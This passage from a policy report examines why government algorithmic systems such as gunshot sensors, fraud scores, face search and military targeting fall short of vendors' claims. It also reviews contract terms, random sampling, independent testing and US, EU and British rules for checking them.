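The military checks its strikes through a routine called battle damage assessment. In the first two stages, analysts establish whether a strike hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, they examine all the relevant intelligence to explain what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and indicated that the United States was responsible. Nobody had ordered the third by early July, although the military almost always orders it promptly after a major strike.

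An American official told CNN that the formal inquiry was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed someone independent of the units involved. The Pentagon had given the inquiry to a general outside Central Command. Other sources thought that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing assessment. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency's third-stage review had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The sources also said that Central Command had shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although other commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it.

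The general submitted findings to Central Command in April. In early July the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting, more than 120 days after the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings again on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the strike was still under investigation, while officials told Bloomberg that the full report, which the Pentagon had not published, had been nearly complete for months.

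## Why measured performance falls short of the claims

Gunshot sensors, fraud scores, face searches and target lists use mostly different technology, but they disappoint their buyers for some of the same reasons, only a few of which are software faults.

### Contracts that ask for the wrong thing, or for nothing

A contract can reward the wrong result, as New York's did when its formula let false alarms raise ShotSpotter's score. Other contracts set no clear standard. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon, wanting Maven quickly, first funded it without well-defined requirements and then could not hold the vendors accountable.

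The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was also short of time when it bought a generative AI tool to help communities plan for disasters. It used an existing contract whose terms did not let it require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, acquired one chatbot without asking for it, because the vendor had added it to maintenance software. An agency that has never written down what a tool is for will struggle to show later that the tool has failed.

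### The same software among different people

A vendor's figure can be right for the people in its test and wrong for the people an agency deals with. Suppose a program catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. The developers test it on past cases, half of them true, and the agency then runs it on all its applicants, of whom 7% are true cases. The share of flagged people who are true cases falls from 80% in the test to about 23% among the applicants.

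| Per 1,000 people | Half are true cases | 7% are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 70 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 56 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 186 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 23% |

The software is unchanged, but it now checks 930 innocent people instead of 500. The total number of flags falls from 500 to 242, so a manager who only counted flags might think the system had become more selective. There was a similar shift between the training data for Amsterdam's welfare model and the city's ordinary caseload.

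The people a system assesses can differ greatly from those in the data used to develop it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use to decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use the score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the cut-off for "high risk" is far too low there and courts detain too many people.

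The worked example is also too optimistic, because it assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same in the new population, and they may not. The health software company Epic sold hundreds of American hospitals an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic said the alarm would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it at least 76% of the time. Outside researchers measured 63%, where chance would give 50%. According to Liu and colleagues, the alarm missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and went off for 18% of all patients. Epic later stopped selling that version.

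### Labels that record what an agency did

Amsterdam's model learned from caseworkers' suspicions. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a child-protection model in Latin America that learned from a different kind of official act, the placement of children in programmes that separate them from their families. The system scores 3.9 million children every month. Officials describe the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicts whether the child will enter one of these programmes. The developers tried five possible targets and kept the one the model could predict best.

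A child whose abuse never came to the agency's attention counts as a low-risk example in the training data. The model also scores 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, although the developers had left both groups out of training and testing. These findings come from an audit that Eticas, the authors' organisation, finished in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released the report, and the published account does not name the country, so outsiders can't check the findings.

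### Data that go stale

The target records in the Minab strike were years out of date. Records can also mislead when every entry is correct, because an agency's own work changes what happens to people. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses "zombie predictions", which come from models trained on data from before a helpful change. If 30% of defendants missed court before a city began sending text reminders, and 20% do now, a model trained on the earlier years will overestimate the risk for nearly everyone.

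A model can also underestimate risk. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model which learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to be readmitted. They were readmitted less often because doctors tended to put them in intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed less attention would have taken away the care that kept them well.

### Staff who ignore the output, or defer to it

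The caseworkers in the employment pilot ignored their tool, while some British investigators treated a face match as evidence. The software's error rate affects which of these happens. In their 2026 paper, Raji and colleagues note that staff who receive too many flags tire of them, and that those who notice obvious mistakes may dismiss correct flags too. At 23% precision, about three flags in four are wrong, and officials soon learn this. The system's recall then overstates what the agency catches, because staff will skip some true cases.

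Staff are more likely to defer to a system when they have no authority to disagree with it. In 2011 Idaho built a formula to set care budgets for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. A lawsuit later forced the state to disclose the formula. Its developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors. A lawyer for the claimants said the officials who heard appeals felt that questioning a result was "beyond my authority and my expertise".

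### Agencies that would rather have more leads

British police chiefs raised the match threshold for face searches, then lowered it again when forces complained about losing leads. Police have an incentive to keep the threshold low because missing a suspect is a failure at their own job, while the harm from pursuing a wrong match falls mostly on a stranger.

Britain's Home Office had made a similar choice over English tests for visa applicants. Raji and colleagues (2022) recount that a television investigation found people sitting the tests for others. The testing organisation, ETS, then used voice recognition to look for more cases. It classed 97% of British tests as suspicious and 58% of the 58,459 tests, or about 34,000, as invalid. The Home Office could not validate these results but began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. If those are shares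 of the invalid results, ETS was wrong about between 340 and 10,000 tests. Some 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won, but only a fraction of them by disproving the allegation.

Flagging too many people is sometimes the right policy. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a Brazilian hospital system, Robot Laura, that is deliberately set to predict about twice as many deaths as occur. A false alarm there mostly takes up a nurse's time. The same setting is much harder to defend when a false alarm leads to a cancelled visa.

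### Figures from the seller, and no budget for others

SoundThinking commissioned the study behind its 97% figure. Smaller vendors often have no study to show. Kuehnert and colleagues found no performance results in 21 fact sheets, 18 of which mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. No vendor in the full set of 39 had used a public test dataset, so a city could not compare two products even when both gave scores. The coalition that collects the sheets mainly checks whether they are complete. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) adds that buyers often lack the capacity to evaluate systems or to negotiate with large technology firms.

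A vendor can also measure accuracy at one setting and promote another. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of Congress at its default setting. The product wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence, but its promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to set a higher threshold was deep in the manuals. At least one police customer said it hadn't known it needed to change the default.

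Few people have a reason to pay for independent tests of these systems. An official who commissions one gains little if the system works and faces an awkward decision if it doesn't. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits or assessments of working systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have listed 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Brazil's national AI plan allots about $4.25 billion, of which less than 0.5% is for oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that auditors are scarce because money for audits is scarce, and that the development banks and foundations that support many of these systems should make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Galdon Clavell's organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and so has an interest in that conclusion,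 but its record supports the point, since a funder prompted its main audits.

### Thirteen federal purchases

GAO's review of 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the VA and GSA shows several of these causes from the buyer's side. Its staff read 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and early 2025. They picked the purchases for variety, so the proportions can't be generalized to federal AI as a whole.

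Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, said they had trouble accessing technical experts. At the VA, the team buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing between bids. A team that struggles with this can't judge a vendor's accuracy claims either.

Costs were also hard to predict. Under one proposal, the licence for software to improve targeting on a new Army combat vehicle would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army turned the proposal down. Staff on another Army project said buyers tend to count the cost of training a model and overlook the computing it needs afterwards. So an accurate system can still fail to deliver the savings that justified it.

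None of the four agencies routinely collected lessons from its purchases. The VA had paid for software to search veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, and retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. That was a sensible decision, but nobody wrote up the lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a model for spotting disaster damage in aerial images confused different types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse in regions it had not been trained on, but they did not document this for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere. By February 2026 FEMA had retired that system as well. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons.

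### Two academic accounts

Raji and colleagues (2022) treat the problem as one of defective products. They sorted by what had gone wrong 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No data could support the prediction | Inferring criminality from a face |
| Engineering | Poor design, data or testing, or no safeguards | Idaho's care budgets |
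| After deployment | The system meets conditions or uses its designers did not plan for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's face searches |
| Communication | The seller overstates or misdescribes what the product does | Amazon's confidence settings |

If these are defects, existing law may cover some of them. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim about a consumer product without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

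The category of impossible tasks is the most debatable. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in it because, they argue, accurate data on where and when crimes occur will never exist. That argument is too strong for software that forecasts reported crime, because anyone with the reports can check the forecasts against them. Plainfield's software failed such a test, which is a better reason to reject it than a general argument that it could not have worked.

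Wang and colleagues make a different argument, about a narrower group of systems. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making a decision about that person from the prediction. From 387 articles and reports they drew 47 possible examples, and they studied eight in detail, including tools for bail, lending, hiring and child protection. They list seven flaws:

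- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The thing predicted is a stand-in for what people care about.
- The training data differ from the place of use.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Technical fixes cannot remove differences in error between groups.
- A proper appeals process uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour in response to the score.

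Using predictions to make decisions can give people perverse incentives. Wang and colleagues cite a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long each patient was expected to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one, which would have given patients less reason to look after the kidneys they had.

Wang and colleagues found full or partial evidence of each of the seven flaws in all eight cases. They argue that such systems should count as illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise. Many of the best-known government failures fall outside their definition of these systems. Michigan's wage averaging used no machine learning, Plainfield's forecasts were about places, and Amsterdam's model copied caseworkers' judgements instead of predicting an event.

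Colorado's child-protection score had at least two of these flaws, since it predicted a stand-in for the real outcome and had limited accuracy, yet it did well in its trial. Such flaws are therefore not enough to decide whether a system does more good than harm. They are a good reason to require the developer to prove that it does, and a randomised trial could provide that proof.

Raji, Wang and Kapoor have since taken a milder position together in the 2026 paper on predictions and interventions. They argue that prediction alone is enough when people already know what their action will do. For example, someone who learns that it will rain should take an umbrella, and doesn't need a study of whether umbrellas work. In 2023 Wang and colleagues said they had found no real policy problem of this kind, but the 2026 paper accepts that there are many.

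The 2026 paper recommends that agencies consider who would benefit from help, as well as who is at most risk, where the effect of the action is uncertain. Many American homelessness services, for example, rank people by how likely they are to become homeless again, but the people ranked highest may not be the ones the available housing support would help most.

### Do the known cases mislead?

Auditors and journalists look for systems with problems. The Netherlands Court of Audit deliberately chose risky algorithms, and Raji and colleagues drew their 283 cases from a database of incidents and controversies. Samples chosen this way are good evidence of how systems fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

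Some systems do perform as forecast. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will become homeless, so that an agency can offer them help with rent. In September 2022 the researchers used it to list the 100 people at greatest risk, while staff kept allocating help as usual. Over the next year 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, close to the 20% the researchers had expected. This result may also be unrepresentative, because teams may be slower to publish live tests that go badly. GAO's 13 purchases are a more neutral sample, but a tiny one. Agencies had retired three of them by February 2026, though not necessarily because they had failed.

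### Is the yardstick too strict?

Wang and colleagues concede that for most uses there is no agreement on how accurate a system must be. The developers of the Latin American child-protection model reported a score of 0.94, which measures how well the model ranks children across all possible thresholds. Eticas calls the score misleading because, at the threshold in use, the model identified only 73% of the children whom the agency later separated from their families.

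The system raises alerts for about 5% of children, so random alerts would have caught about 5% of the children who were separated from their families. The model caught about 15 times as many. However, only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated, so about two of the 50 it flags in every 1,000 will be. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. Offering support to the other 48 families does little harm, but investigating them might do a lot. Eticas is right to warn that a caseworker may read 0.94 as "94% accurate" and stop worrying about the children the model did not flag.

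A newer example allows a direct comparison of a strict measure with a lenient one. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from police reports with names and mentions of race and skin colour removed. At least half of the state's prosecutors' offices remove these details with bc2, a program that uses a language model, and they used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. By the lenient measure, the offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of reports. By the strict one, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, who built bc2, found a rate of 3.3% in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), almost five times as high.

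The test was deliberately harsh. It used longer reports that were likely to contain names and similar details, and one missed name in a 10,000-word narrative counted as a failure. Many of the failures were borderline. The offices, however, could report only the errors that somebody noticed. The true error rate in daily use probably lies between the two figures.

The same study found that a standard can also be too loose. A report can comply fully with California's rule and still give clues to a suspect's race, for instance by naming a neighbourhood. When bc2 also removed locations and more physical details, it eliminated 43.1% of the clues that remained after the legally required redaction, measured by how well the suspect's race could still be predicted.

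### Is the old process worse?

Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and officials knew this only because they had measured it. Liu and colleagues point out that the fixed priority categories agencies use for housing vouchers reflect a loose mix of values and do not aim at any particular result. Wang and colleagues agree that such rules are rarely tested.

A simple formula may be enough to improve on the old process, though. Wang and colleagues cite a study of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a formula with two inputs did almost as well as COMPAS did with 137. An agency that compares a product only with its own staff could pay for software when a simple formula would be enough.

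Comparisons over time are weak evidence of these systems' effects. New Jersey replaced much of its judges' discretion over bail with a risk score in 2017, and the number of people in jail awaiting trial has since fallen by 67%. But other reforms came at about the same time, and Liu and colleagues say it is hard to separate the effects of these changes. The randomised trials are more reliable, but their results differ. They found gains in child protection but detected none in Shreveport's policing.

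### Will newer models close the gap?

A better model helps most when the answer is already in the data, as with a face in a poor image or a name in a badly scanned report. If 7% of cases are true and a model catches 80% of them, its developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 20% to 1.5% for 80% of its flags to be correct. That is plausible for some image tasks but much less so for predicting which family will be in crisis in two years, because part of the cause hasn't happened yet and much of the rest isn't recorded anywhere.

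Even where models do well, checking matters as much as the choice of model. bc2 runs on GPT-4.1, an older model, but Walia and colleagues used the errors they found during validation to cut bc2's failure rate by nearly 80%. It then outperformed the leading open-source alternatives, including one that OpenAI released in April 2026.

Better models don't change what a contract counts, what an old label recorded or how many leads a police force wants. Each new version also makes earlier test results out of date. GSA has begun to address this for the chat models it offers to other agencies by running the leading ones through the same tests over time, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

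## Verification methods and how well they work

An agency has the most power over a vendor before signing the contract. Afterwards it can check only what the contract allows, so some of the most useful checks depend on clauses that a buyer can add at little cost.

### Terms in the contract

In an acceptance test, the buyer collects past cases whose outcomes it knows, has the vendor's software score them, and compares the scores with the outcomes. The buyer does not need the vendor's code. OMB tells US agencies that lack access to a system's code, model or data to query the system and observe the outputs, or to send the vendor test data and get the results back. Sending data is riskier, because a vendor that also receives the outcomes could tune its software to them. The buyer can prevent this by keeping the outcomes to itself and using each set of cases only once.

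The test also needs enough true cases to make passing by luck unlikely. If a contract requires a recall of 90% and the software really catches 80% of true cases, it has about a one in five chance of catching at least 18 out of 20 and passing. With 100 true cases, its chance of passing falls below 1%. However, software with a recall of exactly 90% would also fail the larger test about four times in ten. The buyer can allow for this by setting the pass mark a little below the promised figure.

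Most of the work in an acceptance test is establishing what really happened in each case. An agency that wants the purchase to go through can defeat the test by choosing easy cases, such as clear photographs, or by testing one version and installing another. Amsterdam's pilot was in effect an acceptance test on live welfare applications, and the city rejected its own model as a result.

The contract also needs a target that false alarms cannot improve. New York could replace its ShotSpotter formula with two targets:

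- the share of alerts that officers confirm as shootings
- the share of confirmed shootings that the system detected

In June 2023 officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, or 13%. To reach a 20% target while keeping all 122 confirmed alerts, the vendor would have had to send 330 fewer alerts. If it did this by suppressing every doubtful sound, it would miss more real shootings and fail the second target. Officers who like the system could still undermine both targets by confirming alerts on thin evidence, so an auditor would have to re-examine a sample of their reports.

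New York's police deducted fees when ShotSpotter missed its target, so a buyer will sometimes enforce a numerical target if the contract contains one. Nobody has compared contracts that count false alarms with contracts that do not. The case for targets that count false alarms therefore rests on arithmetic and New York's experience.

An audit clause gives the buyer, and any official auditor, a right to the vendor's test results, logs and version history. It costs almost nothing until somebody uses it, but an agency can defeat its purpose by never using it or by agreeing to keep the results confidential. European Union law has moved towards requiring such access. A company that provides a high-risk AI system must agree in writing with its suppliers what information and technical access they will give it, and since July 2026 the law has listed a breach of this duty as grounds for a fine. The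 duty helps the provider, but a city that buys the finished product has to negotiate its own access.

An expiry clause ends the contract on a set date unless an evaluation shows that the system has achieved the agreed results. New York's police said in 2024 that they could not evaluate ShotSpotter in the six months before its renewal. The clause should therefore also set a start date for the evaluation, perhaps a year before the contract ends. An agency can avoid the clause by extending the contract early, as Chicago did eight months before its inspector general reported. Expiry is also a weak threat once an agency has cut the staff who used to do the work the system now does.

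### Checking a random sample

Contract targets rely on outcomes the agency already records, while random checks reveal outcomes it would otherwise never learn. The agency selects cases at random, both flagged and unflagged by the system, and investigates them all equally thoroughly.

For flagged cases the sample can be small. If p is the expected precision and m the margin of error, the number of cases needed is

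n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a precision near 10% to within 5 percentage points takes a sample of 138. An agency that has no idea what the precision is should assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, 385. Detectives could narrow the dispute over New York's unconfirmed alerts by picking 385 of them at random and looking for video, witnesses and hospital records for each, which patrol officers rarely have time to do.

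An agency has to check many more unflagged people than flagged people to find the same number of true cases, because true cases are so rare among the unflagged. If 1% of unflagged people are true cases, it has to check about 3,000 of them to find 30.

| Group | People | Checked | True cases found | Estimated true cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 95,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 950 (range 640 to 1,360) |

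The system's recall is then about 34%, and the true figure is probably between 27% and 44%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to show that the system fell short if the vendor had promised 80%. Without the second row, the agency would know only that one flag in ten was correct.

The drawback is that 2,970 people who have done nothing wrong go through a check. The system's ordinary flags already lead to checks on 4,500 such people, so the exercise adds two-thirds to that burden, though only once. An agency can reduce the burden by examining records it already holds and contacting people only if something looks wrong. It can also tell them that they were chosen at random, so that a letter does not amount to an accusation.

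An agency can check fewer people if it samples more heavily from those just below the model's threshold, where most of the missed cases should be. Suppose the 10,000 unflagged people with the highest scores include 700 of the 950 missed cases, and the other 85,000 include 250. Checking 1,000 people from each group gives about as precise an estimate as checking 3,000 from the whole 95,000, because a larger share of the checks goes to the group with most of the missed cases. If the model's scores are worthless, this method won't reduce the number of checks needed, but the results will show that the scores are worthless.

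Two types of American tax audit cost $23 and $370 each, so 3,000 checks would cost $69,000 or $1.1 million, depending on the type. Tax and welfare agencies have used random checks for years, and those checks made possible the findings on the IRS, Sweden's parental benefit and Rotterdam's model. Agencies usually ran them for their own purposes, and outsiders only later saw their value for judging an algorithm.

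An agency could defeat the method by investigating the random cases less carefully than the flagged ones, which would make the system appear to miss very little. To prevent this, managers can mix the random cases into the ordinary queue without marking them. They also need to pursue people who don't reply, because the IRS counts an unanswered letter as a successful audit.

Police can plant known cases to test systems for which random checks are the wrong method. Officers should not, for example, stop passers-by at random to learn whether a camera has missed a wanted person. In its early trials of live facial recognition, London's Metropolitan Police put photographs of staff on the watchlist and had them walk past the cameras. A department with gunshot sensors can fire blanks at recorded times and places to measure what share of the shots the sensors detect, without relying on shell casings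 or witnesses. However, planted cases can be easier to detect than real ones, for instance if the volunteers look straight at the camera.

### Independent tests and published results

A specialist laboratory can run tests that most agencies could not. The National Physical Laboratory, for example, tested Britain's face search software and found differences between groups that police could not have measured from their own searches. The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. The laboratory had only 60 Black women among its volunteers, and it would need about 240 to halve the margin of error on their results.

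Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that an independently tested replacement "without bias" would be available to forces from 2027. Forces can therefore use software they know to be biased for more than two years, and the laboratory that tested the software had no power to stop them.

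Laboratory results are less useful when an agency keeps its threshold secret, as the Home Office has done, or uses a software version that nobody tested. A police force could remove most of the resulting doubt by publishing a table every three months with the software version, the threshold, and the number of searches or faces, alerts and wrong alerts, with these counts broken down by sex, age and ethnicity. The Metropolitan Police already includes some of these figures in its log of deployments, which shows that this is practical.

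Published error counts leave out the people the system missed. A police force that published only its false alerts could improve its record by raising the match threshold until the cameras recognised almost nobody, which may have happened at London's railway stations. Alongside its false alerts, a force should publish the results of tests in which known people are planted in the crowd.

Weapons testers also often get involved too late. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test repeatedly and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely left these practices out. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon and the armed services fully accepted seven. All 13 were still open in March 2026, and some of the planned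 policy changes are not due until January 2028. The Pentagon has also cut back its independent testing office.

### Checking secret or private systems

If outsiders cannot access the model or the data, either someone they trust must inspect the system for them, or the agency must prove claims about the system without revealing it.

| Method | Use in government | Use to check AI |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors with security clearance | Routine | Some, with few published results |
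| Agency runs tests that outsiders design | Occasional | Amsterdam's welfare model |
| Secure data rooms | Routine for official statistics | Rare |
| Comparing digital fingerprints of software | Voting machines and slot machines | No well-known case |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | No well-known case | Research only |

Auditors with clearance can read classified test results, but the public benefits only if they publish a number. GAO did so in 1992, when it reported that the strongest evidence of success existed for only about 9% of the Patriot's engagements. An enemy could learn little from that figure about how to defeat the missile. The public has seen only the title of the Pentagon's Maven evaluation and the number of recommendations in it. Both teams had access to secret records, so the main difference is what they released. The method fails if an agency classifies the conclusions as well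 as the evidence. Agencies also struggle to find people who have a clearance and understand machine learning, and getting a clearance can take many months.

When an agency runs outsiders' tests itself, as Amsterdam did, the outsiders have to trust that it used all the records and reported the totals honestly. They can reduce their reliance on trust by adding a few hundred invented records whose correct results they know, comparing the number of records used with published caseloads, and sending an observer to watch one run. These checks cost little, but the agency has to agree to them.

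In a secure data room, approved researchers analyse individual records on a computer that the data's owner controls, and staff check the results for personal information before anything leaves. Statistics offices in Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States have run such arrangements for years. The US Treasury similarly reviewed the results of the American tax study before publication. Courts can also let an expert read source code under conditions that protect trade secrets, as in the New Jersey DNA case. The method fails if the agency uses its review to block unwelcome findings, so the rules should let it remove only personal information and secrets.

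None of these methods proves that the system an auditor tested is the one in daily use. A hash, or digital fingerprint, can help show this. It is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. The laboratory publishes the hash of the version it tested, and an inspector later compares it with the hash of the installed version. Election officials and gambling regulators already do this for voting and slot machines. For AI, the file has to include the threshold and other settings as well as the model. An inspector also needs access to the computer, which is difficult to get when the vendor runs the software on its own servers.

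An agency can go further with a zero-knowledge proof. It commits to one model by publishing the model's hash, then attaches to each decision a mathematical proof that this model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. In 2017, Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using such methods to hold government decision-making to account, and researchers have since built them for neural networks. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, and it shows only that the agency used the same model, not that the model is good. Publishing the version number would have been enough to reveal that British police were using an outdated release for face searches.

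### American federal rules

OMB's 2025 memorandum is the main US federal rule on testing AI that affects people. Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must estimate the system's benefits compared with those of its existing process, calculate costs and savings, and have someone who did not work on the system review the assessment. These checks are sensible, and few of the agencies described earlier had done them. But OMB sets no minimum accuracy, and the reviewer works for the agency that wants to use the system.

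OMB's definition of AI also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it would not cover Michigan's wage averaging, Australia's Robodebt or the Dutch fraud scorecard. The requirements do not apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems, city police forces or state welfare agencies.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* describes a companion memorandum on how agencies should buy AI. OMB had already encouraged agencies to consider contract terms on monitoring and evaluation. That advice is not binding, but agencies must stop using high-impact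 AI that does not meet the requirements.

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April 3, 2026, deadline and checked their answers against their inventories.

| Agency | What the inventory showed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Safeguard answers for 90 deployed high-impact uses, with four others retired or moved back to development |
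| Energy | Two high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft Copilot, relabelled as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use relabelled as not high-impact, and another in operation without all the safeguards |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | One high-impact use retired, and no information on appeals for the other two |
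| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health | No updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect. In 2023 GAO recommended that the VA complete its inventory, and Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, told Congress that the department still had not done so in September 2025. Seven months later the VA had filled in the new safeguard fields for 90 systems. Agencies may respond better to a rule that can force them to switch a system off than to a recommendation. But the VA's answers describe procedures, and its inspectors' findings on chat tools show that a system can avoid the rule if the department does not label it high-impact.

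Agencies rarely used waivers. Most did not mention them, according to FedScoop, and the Energy Department, one of the few with a waiver in use, had granted it for a laboratory tool that it did not class as high-impact. Relabelling a system as not high-impact exempts it from all the requirements. Some of the new labels may be right, since a general writing assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone, but no outside body has to approve them.

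### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require more than OMB does. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, migration and welfare, will have to meet standards for data quality and accuracy and state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement.

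| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain uses, including most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as policing, migration and benefits |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI that is part of a regulated product |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

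A system already in use before December 2027 does not have to meet the standards before 2030 unless its design changes significantly. Rotterdam used its welfare model for four years. A city that installed a similar one in 2026 and used it for as long could retire it in 2030 without ever having to meet them.

The EU AI Act also creates an EU database of high-risk systems, but the public will not see the police entries. *Article 49* puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Unlike the public entries, these omit the description of the system's data and logic, the summary of the agency's assessment of the effects on people's rights, and the instructions for use, which should contain the accuracy figures. Officials with access will therefore have to request those figures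 separately.

The July amendment also weakened the public part of the database. A provider that decides a system in a high-risk area does not pose a significant risk must still register that decision, but no longer has to include a summary of its reasons. It must write the reasons down, and national authorities can ask for them, but journalists and researchers will see only the conclusion. The same gap let American agencies relabel their systems with little explanation.

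The Act does not apply to AI that armed forces or security services use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a target-selection system such as Maven. If a police force later used the same software to identify suspects, the Act would cover that use.

### Britain's plans

Britain has no specific law on police facial recognition. The government consulted on one from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its response on November 4. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes replacing several existing roles with a single oversight body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, the body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology. The government also promises a legal code of practice and independent testing for bias by age, gender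 and race.

An injunction would be a stronger sanction than any available to the National Physical Laboratory, the police inspectorate or New York's auditors. In 2024, a regulator with that power could have challenged the decision to return to the lower match threshold, but only if someone had told it about the bias, and nobody told the Information Commissioner's Office.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, holds one of the roles that the new body would replace. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked whether the body would have enough money and expertise, and who would judge whether each technology works. The government has not yet answered. Its announcement concentrates on bias, but a system can be unbiased and still perform poorly for every group.

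The government had not put its facial recognition bill to Parliament by mid-November, and police use of the technology has grown in the meantime. According to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026), a House of Lords committee chair asked in July why ministers had let forces move from mobile to fixed cameras before legislating. The home secretary replied that the technology already had a legal basis. The government has since paid to triple the number of camera vans. On November 25 a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry into whether police technology delivers its intended benefits (Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026)). The inquiry addresses performance more directly than the bill appears to.

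### Rules that nobody enforced

Since 2020, New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act has required the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and to invite public comments before using a new one. The department published its ShotSpotter policy because of this law. The Act sets no penalty for violations. The inspector general for the police checks compliance and can recommend changes but cannot order them.

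In November 2022 the inspector general's first review found that the police had published policies, but that many used much the same general wording and some covered several technologies. The police rejected most of the review's recommendations. The Act has produced some useful disclosures and a record of public objections. But it does not require the police to report error rates, so even full compliance would not have revealed how few ShotSpotter alerts officers confirm.

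By December 2023, three years after a presidential order on trustworthy AI, GAO found that 10 of 23 federal agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them. OMB had not yet issued the guidance to agencies on buying and using AI that the law required. No agency lost funding or had to switch off a system as a result.

These rules required documents when the useful evidence was a number. They also let the agency decide whether it had complied, and stronger penalties would fix only this second weakness.

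### Ranking the methods

This ranking orders methods by how often they have produced a reliable performance figure for a real government system. It leaves out randomised trials, which measure whether a system improves results.

| Rank | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
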